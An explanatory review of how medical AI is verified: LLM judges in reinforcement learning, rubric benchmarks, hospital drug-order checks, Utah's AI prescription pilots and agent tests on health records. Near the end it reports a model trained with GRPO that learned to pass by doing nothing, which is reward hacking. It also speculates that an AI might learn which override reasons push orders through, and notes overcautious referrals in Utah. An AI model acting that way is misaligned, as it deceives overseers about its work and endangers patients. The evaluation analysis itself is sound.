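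The first stage uses the judge to search for reasoning that leads to the right answer. GPT-4o answers a question, and if the judge rejects the answer, GPT-4o tries again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as returning to an earlier step or exploring a new path. The search restarts after three failed revisions, and the team discards the question after three failed searches.

Another question concerns a 51-year-old man with a weak, enlarged heart and an irregular heartbeat. GPT-4o first gave alcohol as the cause, then poor blood supply to the heart, then alcohol again. Its fourth answer, a persistently fast heart rhythm, matched the reference answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the four attempts as one train of thought, with phrases such as "But wait", for a Llama 3.1 model to imitate.

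This search allows up to 12 answers per question, so the judge has up to 12 chances to accept a wrong one. If the judge accepted 3% of wrong answers at random, it would accept one in 31% of the questions that had 12 wrong answers (1 − 0.97^12). The accepted answer and its reasoning would then become training material.

The second stage trains the fine-tuned model on the remaining questions with PPO. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts the model's answer, 0.1 if the judge rejects it, and 0 if the model skips the reasoning.

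Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. Averaged over five sets of medical and science questions, the original Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58.4%. Fine-tuning it on the original multiple-choice questions gave 58.2%, so exposure to the exam material alone did not help. The other versions did better:

| What the model learned to write | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
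|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| Short reasoning, then answer | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Long reasoning from the search, then answer | 63.0% | 67.1% |

Reinforcement learning added about 1 point for the model that gave only answers and about 4 for the one that wrote long reasoning. Chen and colleagues think longer reasoning gives the model more to explore and improve. The comparison does not include a model trained with exact matching, so it doesn't show how much the judge's better accuracy contributed. The team also found that longer training could make the model worse.

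### Grading the reasoning

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, measured what happens to explanations when the reward depends on the letter. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on MedQA with GRPO. Some first imitated reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Language models then counted the sound medical claims in each explanation and the unsupported or made-up ones. The results on MedQA's test questions were:

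| Training | Accuracy | Sound claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.95% | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Reward for letter and format | 50.35% | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| Multi-part reward | 52.41% | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Imitation, then reward for letter and format | 51.07% | 11.09 | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then multi-part reward | 53.07% | 12.95 | 0.76 |

With the reward for answer letter and format, accuracy rose by 8 points, but unsupported claims rose by 75%. Both also rose on the two other question sets.

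The multi-part reward is the team's remedy, which they call Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO):

reward = 10 × accuracy + structure + 0.5 × consistency

The accuracy score is 1 if the model picks the right letter and 0 otherwise. The model earns 1 point for structure if it separates its first impression, its analysis and its conclusion, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency score is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages the model from drifting into another language. The maximum total is 12, and 10 of those points are for the right letter.

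None of the three parts checks whether a medical statement is true. If the model invents a laboratory result in its analysis and cites it in the conclusion, it earns the same 0.5 as it would for citing a real one. Training with CRPO still produced better explanations than training with the simpler reward. For every 100 sound claims, the model made about 11 unsupported ones before training, 18 after training with the letter-and-format reward, and 11 after CRPO. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 first seems to have mattered more, since the figure then fell to 7 even with the simpler reward and to 6 with CRPO. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check these results, because language models did all the counting.

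A verifier can also look up evidence to check the reasoning it grades. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med-TIV, a verifier that reads a question and a model's reasoning, searches research abstracts and medical textbooks as often as it needs to, and decides whether the reasoning contains an error. During training, it received a reward when its verdict matched a stored label for the whole piece of reasoning.

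The team used Med-TIV to choose among answers. A model answered each question up to 32 times, Med-TIV discarded the answers whose reasoning it judged faulty, and the most common remaining answer won. Accuracy on MedQA depended heavily on which model was answering:

| Model answering | One attempt | Most common answer | Most common answer after Med-TIV's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 75.26% |
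| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.96% |

Med-TIV's verifier added almost 9 points for the smaller model but less than 1 for the larger one. Search contributed little in a separate test with the smaller model, where a verifier trained without it reached 69.60% and one trained with it reached 70.54%. Med-TIV's library may lack recent findings, rare diseases and local guidelines. Its developers report exam accuracy but not how often physicians agree with its verdicts.

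### Facts a patient may leave out

Exam questions also supply the facts needed to answer them. The question about the woman who had been to India gives her travel history, temperature and blood results in one paragraph. A real patient might mention only a headache and chills, and the model would have to ask about the rest.

Models do much worse when they have to gather the facts themselves. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy in AgentClinic, where a program plays the patient, can drop to a tenth of its level on static questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simulated psychiatric interviews. On objective measures, the strongest medical model scored 27 points below medical trainees and 37 below experts.

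Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

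The Oxford-led team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, naming possible conditions and choosing what to do. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

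Some of the loss came from people leaving out information the models needed. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their results with the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those.

Users also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

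Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients were also poor predictors. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and did well on different scenarios than people did. The scores from AgentClinic and MentalHospital may therefore be weak evidence of how real patients would fare.

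The study took place between August and October 2024. Today's models are much stronger and may also be better at asking questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether progress on exams will help real users. A higher exam score would not settle this, because the exam doesn't test whether a model can get the facts from a person. The study's participants were acting out a scenario, so real patients could do better or worse.

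### Rubrics for open-ended replies

When a patient leaves out important facts, the best reply may be a question, and exact matching cannot reward that. Supporters of rubrics argue that rubrics can cover this kind of open-ended care. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the grader decides whether a reply meets each one. One criterion might be that the reply asks how suddenly a headache began, and another that it tells the user to call an ambulance.

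HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and was developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. *Medmarks* notes that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations listed by physicians. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all. One subset uses 34 standard criteria, validated by several physicians, to grade critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

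In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), each criterion carries positive points for desirable content or negative points for errors and risks. A conversation's score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum positive points.

Suppose a rubric for the student with the severe headache gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other symptoms, 4 for plain language and −8 for suggesting painkillers and sleep first. A reply that meets all four criteria gets (10 + 6 + 4 − 8)/20, or 0.6, which is a respectable score even though the reply gives contradictory advice about an emergency. Averaging over thousands of conversations makes such replies even harder to notice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, the worst-case performance of leading models on HealthBench was about a third below their average.

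GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 was one of the two models that outscored physicians on the test, so it was grading its own replies and may have missed errors it would make itself. Other groups can choose a different grader, so their scores may not be comparable. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, uses GPT-4o-mini by default.

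HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, extends the approach to clinicians' own work. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). At least three physicians reviewed every example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.4 model beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

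### How well graders agree with physicians

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians grade the same replies independently. The two agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may therefore differ from any one of them on about a quarter of criteria.

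Another measure is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a grader credits criteria a physician did not, or misses criteria the physician credited. The two physicians in Japan scored 0.756 against each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested graders on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical replies and averaged the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 against two groups of physicians, and a small model trained for the task scored 0.826.

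The highest agreement rate comes from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 items. But all the replies came from one model, GLM-5, and another model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

An overall figure can also hide criteria on which a grader is unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model graders with clinicians in which even the best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several graders helped little. The paper recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

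A rubric can be wrong for the patient's country. Some HealthBench criteria are based on emergency numbers, drugs or guidelines that don't apply in Japan, and translating the criteria into Japanese does not fix this. In one case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have penalized a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. When Hisada and colleagues replaced translated criteria with ones adapted to Japan, 17.7% of the verdicts on the changed criteria flipped. Grading the same replies again changed 7.3%, so grading noise alone does not explain the difference. The ranking of the 18 models they tested stayed much the same, so a rubric can rank models reasonably well while misjudging many individual replies.

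Developers can combine code with language model graders. In PhysicianBench, which tests models on tasks in electronic health records, Liu and colleagues use code to check that a prescription has the right drug, dose and frequency. If the tested model reports a stroke risk score in its notes, a language model grader extracts the number and code compares it with the score calculated from the record. A language model grader applies a rubric only to the clinical reasoning and written documentation, which code cannot check.

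## Medication orders checked against dose limits and drug lists

Hospitals were running automated verifiers on medication orders long before language models existed. When a doctor orders a drug in an electronic health record, software compares the order with the patient's data and with a commercial medication knowledge base. The knowledge base contains rules about doses, interactions and other hazards, which serve as the specification. If the order breaks a rule, the software warns the doctor or blocks the order.

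The same rules could block a bad order from a language model. Hospitals also have years of test results on how well the rules work, more than exist for most verifiers in medicine.

### What the software checks

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings that hospitals can change in one knowledge base, Medi-Span. The first four rows of the table are based on that description, and the last row gives the usual choices for kidney function.

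| Check | What the program compares | What the hospital or vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range | The dose with a limit per dose, per day or per kg | How far over the limit a dose must be to trigger a warning |
| Allergy | The drug with the patient's recorded allergies | Whether to warn about the same drug only, its class or related classes |
| Interaction | The drug with the patient's other drugs | How severe and how well documented an interaction must be |
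| Duplicate | The drug with current orders of the same type | Which drug classes count |
| Kidney function | The dose with a limit for the patient's estimated clearance | Which formula and cut-off to use, and how old a blood test may be |

Some of these comparisons have only one answer for a given record. A dose of 660 mg is below a limit of 1,000 mg, and two active orders for the same tablet are a duplicate. If the allergy list includes amoxicillin, an order for it is a match. But some patients with a penicillin allergy need a cephalosporin, a related antibiotic that most of them tolerate. Somebody has to decide in advance whether that order should trigger a warning.

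Interaction warnings depend heavily on each hospital's settings. Some hospitals have reclassified interactions from severe to moderate so that fewer warnings appear. The same pair of drugs can trigger a warning in one hospital but not in another that bought the same product. Settings can also change the effective dose limit. If a hospital warns only about doses more than 25% over a limit of 15 mg per kg, no warning appears until the dose exceeds 18.75 mg per kg.

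### A child's weight in the wrong unit

The pound-kilogram mix-up described earlier can get past several dose limits at once. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, or 44 lb, and a nurse records 44 kg. The doctor orders paracetamol (acetaminophen) at 15 mg per kg every six hours. The software calculates 15 × 44 = 660 mg per dose, but the child should get 300 mg.

| Limit | Calculated from the record | What the child receives |
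|---|---|---|
| 15 mg per kg in one dose | 15 mg per kg, pass | 33 mg per kg |
| 1,000 mg in one dose (adult limit) | 660 mg, pass | 660 mg |
| 75 mg per kg in a day | 60 mg per kg, pass | 132 mg per kg |

One dose of this size is unlikely to hurt the child, but several days of such doses could damage the liver. Also checking the per-day limit doesn't help, because it is calculated from the same wrong weight as the per-dose limit.

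The adult limit does not depend on weight, so it can catch this error, but only in bigger children. If a child's true weight is w kg, the mistaken record shows about 2.2w and the dose is 15 × 2.2w, or 33w mg. That exceeds 1,000 mg only when w is above about 30 kg, a typical weight for a nine- or ten-year-old. Smaller children get 2.2 times the intended dose without triggering a warning.

A better check would compare the weight with something recorded separately, such as the child's age or last known weight. Most children who weigh 20 kg are five or six years old, and 44 kg is far outside the usual range at that age. The program could prompt the nurse to weigh the child again. Occasionally the child really will weigh 44 kg, but that false fail adds only a minute.

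### Testing live hospital systems with dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of US hospitals, runs a test that measures how often these checks catch a dangerous order. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. Hospital staff download a set of fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admit them in the live record system. A clinician then enters the test orders and records every warning or block. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.

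The score is the share of dangerous orders that triggered the right warning or block. The test leaves out drugs that the hospital does not stock. It also includes harmless control orders. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report warnings on too many of these control orders or take longer than six hours, which happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year.

Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals:

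| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergy (basic) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis (advanced) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Basic checks cover allergies, interactions, duplicates, single doses and how the drug is given. Advanced checks cover daily doses, age, diagnoses, laboratory results and any follow-up orders a drug requires. Advanced checks generally need more of the patient's record, which must be complete and up to date.

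The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812 over those years, so the averages do not track the same hospitals over time. Participation is voluntary, and Classen and colleagues think participating hospitals are probably more interested in safety than the rest. If so, the national average was below 65.6%.

Almost 3,000 hospitals used the test in 2024. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%, with hospitals still scoring lower on advanced checks. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Leapfrog changed the content and scoring from 2020. Among other changes, it dropped the allergy orders, which hospitals nearly always got right. That would tend to lower the average, so the real improvement may be larger than the difference in scores.

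Scores also varied widely around the 75% average. In 2024, 17 hospitals in one health system scored between 69% and 93%. In another system, 16 hospitals scored between 26% and 89%. Within each system, all the hospitals used the same record software and knowledge base.

Leapfrog publishes the results with a verbal rating. The standard was initially lenient, and in 2017 a hospital that missed half of the dangerous orders could still receive the top rating, "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards". Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, used that 50% cut-off to test whether a bad rating makes hospitals improve. Over the next year, hospitals just below the cut-off improved by 8.4 percentage points more than hospitals just above it, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8).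 The clear gains were in basic checks, which may be quicker to switch on.

### The product and the hospitals that use it

A low score could mean that the knowledge base lacks the right rules or that the hospital isn't using them. To tell these causes apart, Co and colleagues ran the Leapfrog test on Medi-Span outside any hospital's record system, with every warning switched on. They compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018. Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells the product.

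| Type of order | Medi-Span as designed | Hospitals using it, average |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24.2% to 100%. Medi-Span caught all the orders that could kill the patient, which were counted separately, and the hospitals caught 81.2% of them on average. Both sets of scores exclude checks involving laboratory results and drug monitoring, because the team could not test those in Medi-Span alone.

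The difference seems to come mostly from how hospitals set the product up. The brand of record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and in every category some hospitals scored 0% and others 100%. A score of 0% suggests that a hospital had switched the check off or that it was not working. Missing data can also prevent a check from working. Medi-Span has rules for drugs that harm a fetus, but they cannot trigger if the record does not show that the patient is pregnant, and most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date.

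Hospitals prevented wrong-route orders better than the product did. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is given into a vein and can kill if injected into the fluid around the spine. Some hospitals have removed the spinal option from the ordering screen, which protects the patient without relying on a warning that the doctor might ignore. The same approach would work for an AI system that places orders through a menu.

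### Fewer injuries, and warnings that doctors ignore

The Leapfrog test measures what the software does, so its value depends on whether a higher score means fewer injured patients. The main evidence is a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues, which compared hospitals' scores with their rates of preventable adverse drug events (medication injuries that better care could have avoided). Co and colleagues cite the result as 43% fewer such events for every 5% increase in score, while Classen and colleagues cite it as 4 fewer per 100 admissions.

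An effect that large is hard to take literally. If 5% means five percentage points, the first figure implies that the rise in scores from 53.9% to 65.6% between 2009 and 2018 should have prevented almost three-quarters of these injuries. The second figure implies that it should have prevented practically all of them, because the two figures together give a starting rate of about 9 per 100 admissions. Yet Classen and colleagues describe medication safety problems as still unacceptably common. Hospitals that set up their checks carefully probably also take care with other things, such as having pharmacists review orders, and the comparison cannot separate those effects. It is reasonable evidence that the score measures something real, but it doesn't reliably show how much a better score would help.

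The score also doesn't account for most false alarms. According to Holmgren and Bates, the test includes harmless "nuisance" orders to detect excessive warnings, but these are scored separately and don't affect the overall score. So a hospital can raise its overall score by turning on more warnings, as long as it stays under the limit for control orders. The 94% for Medi-Span has the same weakness, because it comes from a setup with every warning on and the study didn't measure how many safe orders would also trigger one.

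False alarms matter because doctors can override most warnings. Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023) note in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* that doctors often override poorly designed warnings, and may learn to ignore warnings if they face too many warnings and clicks.

Suppose doctors at a hospital place 10,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous. With every warning on, the software flags 94% of the dangerous orders and, say, 10% of the safe ones. With fewer warnings on, it flags 66% of the dangerous orders and 2% of the safe ones. Suppose also that doctors act on 30% of the justified warnings when every warning is on and 60% when fewer are on.

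| | Every warning on | Fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged | 47 | 33 |
| Safe orders flagged | 995 | 199 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 14 | 20 |

With these invented response rates, the quiet setup stops more dangerous orders even though its score is 28 points lower. The noisy setup flags 47 dangerous orders and the quiet one flags 33, so whatever the real rates are, the noisy setup stops more only if doctors act on its justified warnings more than about 70% as often as they act on the quiet setup's (33/47). A hospital would need to measure its own response rates to know which setup is safer.

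Safer systems do not seem to be more annoying to use. Classen, Longhurst and their colleagues compared Leapfrog scores with ratings from 5,689 clinicians at 112 hospitals. Each extra point on a five-point scale of user experience was associated with a Leapfrog score 1.1 percentage points higher. The difference is small, and on average only 18% of clinicians answered the survey. Doctors also seem more likely to accept warnings that take account of the particular patient, according to studies cited by Co and colleagues.

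An AI system would not get tired of warnings, but if it can override them by typing a reason, and training rewards it for completing orders, it may learn which reasons get an order through. A hard block would be safer with an AI, but a correct order blocked by mistake would have to wait until a person stepped in.

### AI renewals in Utah

Language models can also check whether a prescription is appropriate. Utah has gone furthest in trying this with real patients. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI chatbot, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits renewals to 192 listed drugs. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot change the dose or start a new drug.

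To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

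A simple program can verify the early steps because they are yes-or-no checks of whether the drug is on the list and whether the label matches the pharmacy record. These checks don't establish whether the patient should still be taking the drug. For example, a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure may have recently become pregnant. Lisinopril is on the list, but it can harm a fetus. Her name, dose and pharmacy record all match, so the renewal passes unless the chatbot asks whether she is pregnant and she knows that she is.

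The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap and lists what a pharmacy record may leave out, including recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy and a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It also concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve many requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring full medical records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

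That comparison is fair for many of the drugs, but the list includes some riskier ones. The memorandum, which came four months after the pilot began, describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes blood tests for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

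The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

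### How often physicians agreed with the AI

The state's first five months of data give a rough estimate of how well the AI separates routine renewals from those that need a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

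For 100 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician thought renewal was fine | Physician thought more was needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI referred the case | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Measured against the physician's opinion, the AI caught about 75% of the cases that needed more attention (19.3 of 25.8) and wrongly flagged about 12% of those that did not (8.7 of 74.2). The 91% agreement rate is higher than the 75% detection rate because most requests were routine.

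A physician who wants a blood test has not necessarily found a dangerous renewal, so missing a quarter of such cases is less alarming than it sounds. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that no one had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office also says that outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

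But the estimate could also be too favourable, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the pregnant woman does not mention her pregnancy and the chatbot does not ask, the physician may also approve the lisinopril, and the case would count as agreement. Physicians may also be more likely to agree because they are reviewing a decision the AI has already proposed.

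Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a company study with a similar limitation. In 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%, so the two often agreed on treatment despite different diagnoses.

A version of the Leapfrog test would give a firmer answer. Testers could create fictional patients with known hazards, such as a recent pregnancy or a drug that another doctor has stopped, and count how many hazards the AI catches. Some of the patients should mention the hazard only if the AI asks. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI tools for medication orders in much the same way at least once a year, because the tools' performance can change as local data change.

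### Reviewing the first patients in stages

Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces the physicians' role in three stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that physicians were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

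Reviewing 250 patients is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. This is the 95% upper limit, using the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or one in 400. Both figures assume that the reviewers would notice every serious error.

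In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI to write first prescriptions as well. Nolla Health's app treats mild to moderate acne in adults. It scores the acne from photographs taken at five angles and picks a treatment from a restricted list, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list has eight skin treatments, including creams and gels.

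Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes oral drugs, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Software can enforce the exclusion of oral drugs perfectly because no oral drugs are on the list, but it has to rely on patients to report pregnancy.

The list also cannot show that the patient has acne. Rosacea, a skin disease that causes redness and bumps, can look similar in a photograph, and some acne creams make it worse. If the app mistakes rosacea for acne and picks a cream from the list, the prescription meets every rule a program can check, and only someone who recognizes the rosacea would catch the error.

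Two physicians therefore review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them weekly. After that, they check at least 10% each month. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", which are reasons why the patient should not get the drug.

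The second requirement is strict, but few of the first 100 patients may have a hard stop. If ten do, an AI that misses one in ten hard stops would still catch all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Adding test patients with known hard stops would make the requirement much more informative, and could be done before any real patient uses the app.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla states that it does not endorse the app, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's terms had included such a disclaimer, and in May the state asked the company to remove it.

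Once physicians check only 10% of prescriptions, they will not see nine out of ten mistakes. A mistake with Nolla's creams will probably cause red, dry or peeling skin, which the patient will notice and can report. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians can check as few as 5% of prescriptions. An unsuitable renewal of a blood thinner may cause no symptoms until the patient bleeds.

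## Standing orders carried out in electronic health records

A standing order lets hospital staff give a treatment without asking a doctor each time, as long as the patient meets written conditions. For example, Houston Methodist's *OUTPATIENT ELECTROLYTE REPLACEMENT* (2022) calls for 20 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium chloride for a patient whose blood potassium is 3.3 or 3.4 mEq/L, and 40 mEq for one at 3.0 to 3.2 mEq/L. Too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and too much can stop the heart.

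Several teams have tested whether an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, can carry out orders like this one. The agent looks up the laboratory result, applies the threshold and places the order itself, and a verifier grades what it did. Hospital alerts, by contrast, check an order that a doctor has placed.

The agent works through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format for exchanging health records. FHIR stores each fact as a separate resource. A laboratory result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a request for a test or referral is a ServiceRequest. Software uses different commands to read and create resources.

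Stanford researchers released the first version of MedAgentBench, a test of such agents, in 2025. It has 300 tasks of ten types, and the best of the 12 models they tried passed 69.67% of them. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, added ten more types with 30 tasks each. A language model drafted the new tasks, and a physician picked the most clinically relevant ones.

### One potassium order, from query to grade

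One task tells the agent to check a patient's latest potassium and, if it is low, order a replacement dose. The agent must also "pair this order" with a blood test at 8 am the next day. The dosing rule is 10 mEq for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5. For a patient at 2.8, that gives:

dose = (3.5 − 2.8) / 0.1 × 10 = 70 mEq

To pass, the agent has to do the following:

1. Search the patient's Observations for potassium and find the latest value, 2.8.
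2. Compare it with 3.5 and calculate the dose.
3. Create a MedicationRequest for 70 mEq of oral potassium, with the product's exact code.
4. Create a ServiceRequest for a potassium test the next morning, with the test's code and the right time.
5. End the task in the required format.

*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader, a rule-based program that is 1,340 lines long in the paper's version. The grader reads the same records as the agent, determines what the order should be and compares the fields of the agent's order with the correct ones. For example, if the patient's potassium is 4.2, the agent should order nothing.

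The grade depends on which protocol the grader uses. At a potassium level of 2.8, Houston Methodist's staff would give 40 mEq and contact a doctor or nurse practitioner, but an agent that did the same in MedAgentBench would fail.

An agent's score also depends on how the grader reads the instruction. An agent that Chen and colleagues built with GPT-4.1 sometimes ordered the morning blood test for patients whose potassium was normal, and the grader counted this as a failure. They concede that a person could plausibly misread the instruction to "pair this order" with the test in the same way. When they gave the agent written notes on its past failures, its success rate on the original 300 tasks rose from 91% to 98%.

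### Passing by doing nothing

Mantravadi and colleagues audited both sets of tasks by running an agent that ended every task immediately with an empty answer. The agent passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks without opening a record.

Many of those passes were correct because the patient needed no action, which was the case in 70% to 97% of the tasks in four of the newer task types. But the grader could not distinguish an agent that had checked the record and correctly done nothing from one that had never checked it.

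This did more damage in training than in testing. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on the uncorrected tasks. A small model rarely gets every field of an order right, so nearly all its attempts to act fail, but it earns full reward on two tasks in five by doing nothing. Within 200 training steps, the model no longer passed any task that required action.

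This is a simple form of reward hacking. A model that does nothing still scores 41.7%, so someone who looked only at the overall score might have missed the hacking.

### Repairing the tasks and the reward

The team made four repairs to produce MedAgentBench-v3. They wrote down format rules that the grader had enforced but the agent had not been given, fixed the date that one grader used, and labelled the tasks that an empty answer passes. They also removed tasks so that no task type had more tasks requiring no action than tasks requiring action. Of the 508 tasks in the new version, 45 require no action, so an agent that does nothing now scores 8.9%.

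If an empty answer passed about 250 of the original 600 tasks, only about 350 could have required anything, and removing tasks cannot raise that number to 463. Some tasks must have been relabelled or graded differently, which the paper does not explain. "Action" is a loose term here, since it includes looking up a patient's age or record number, where the agent has to return an answer but places no order.

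The new reward adds up several terms:

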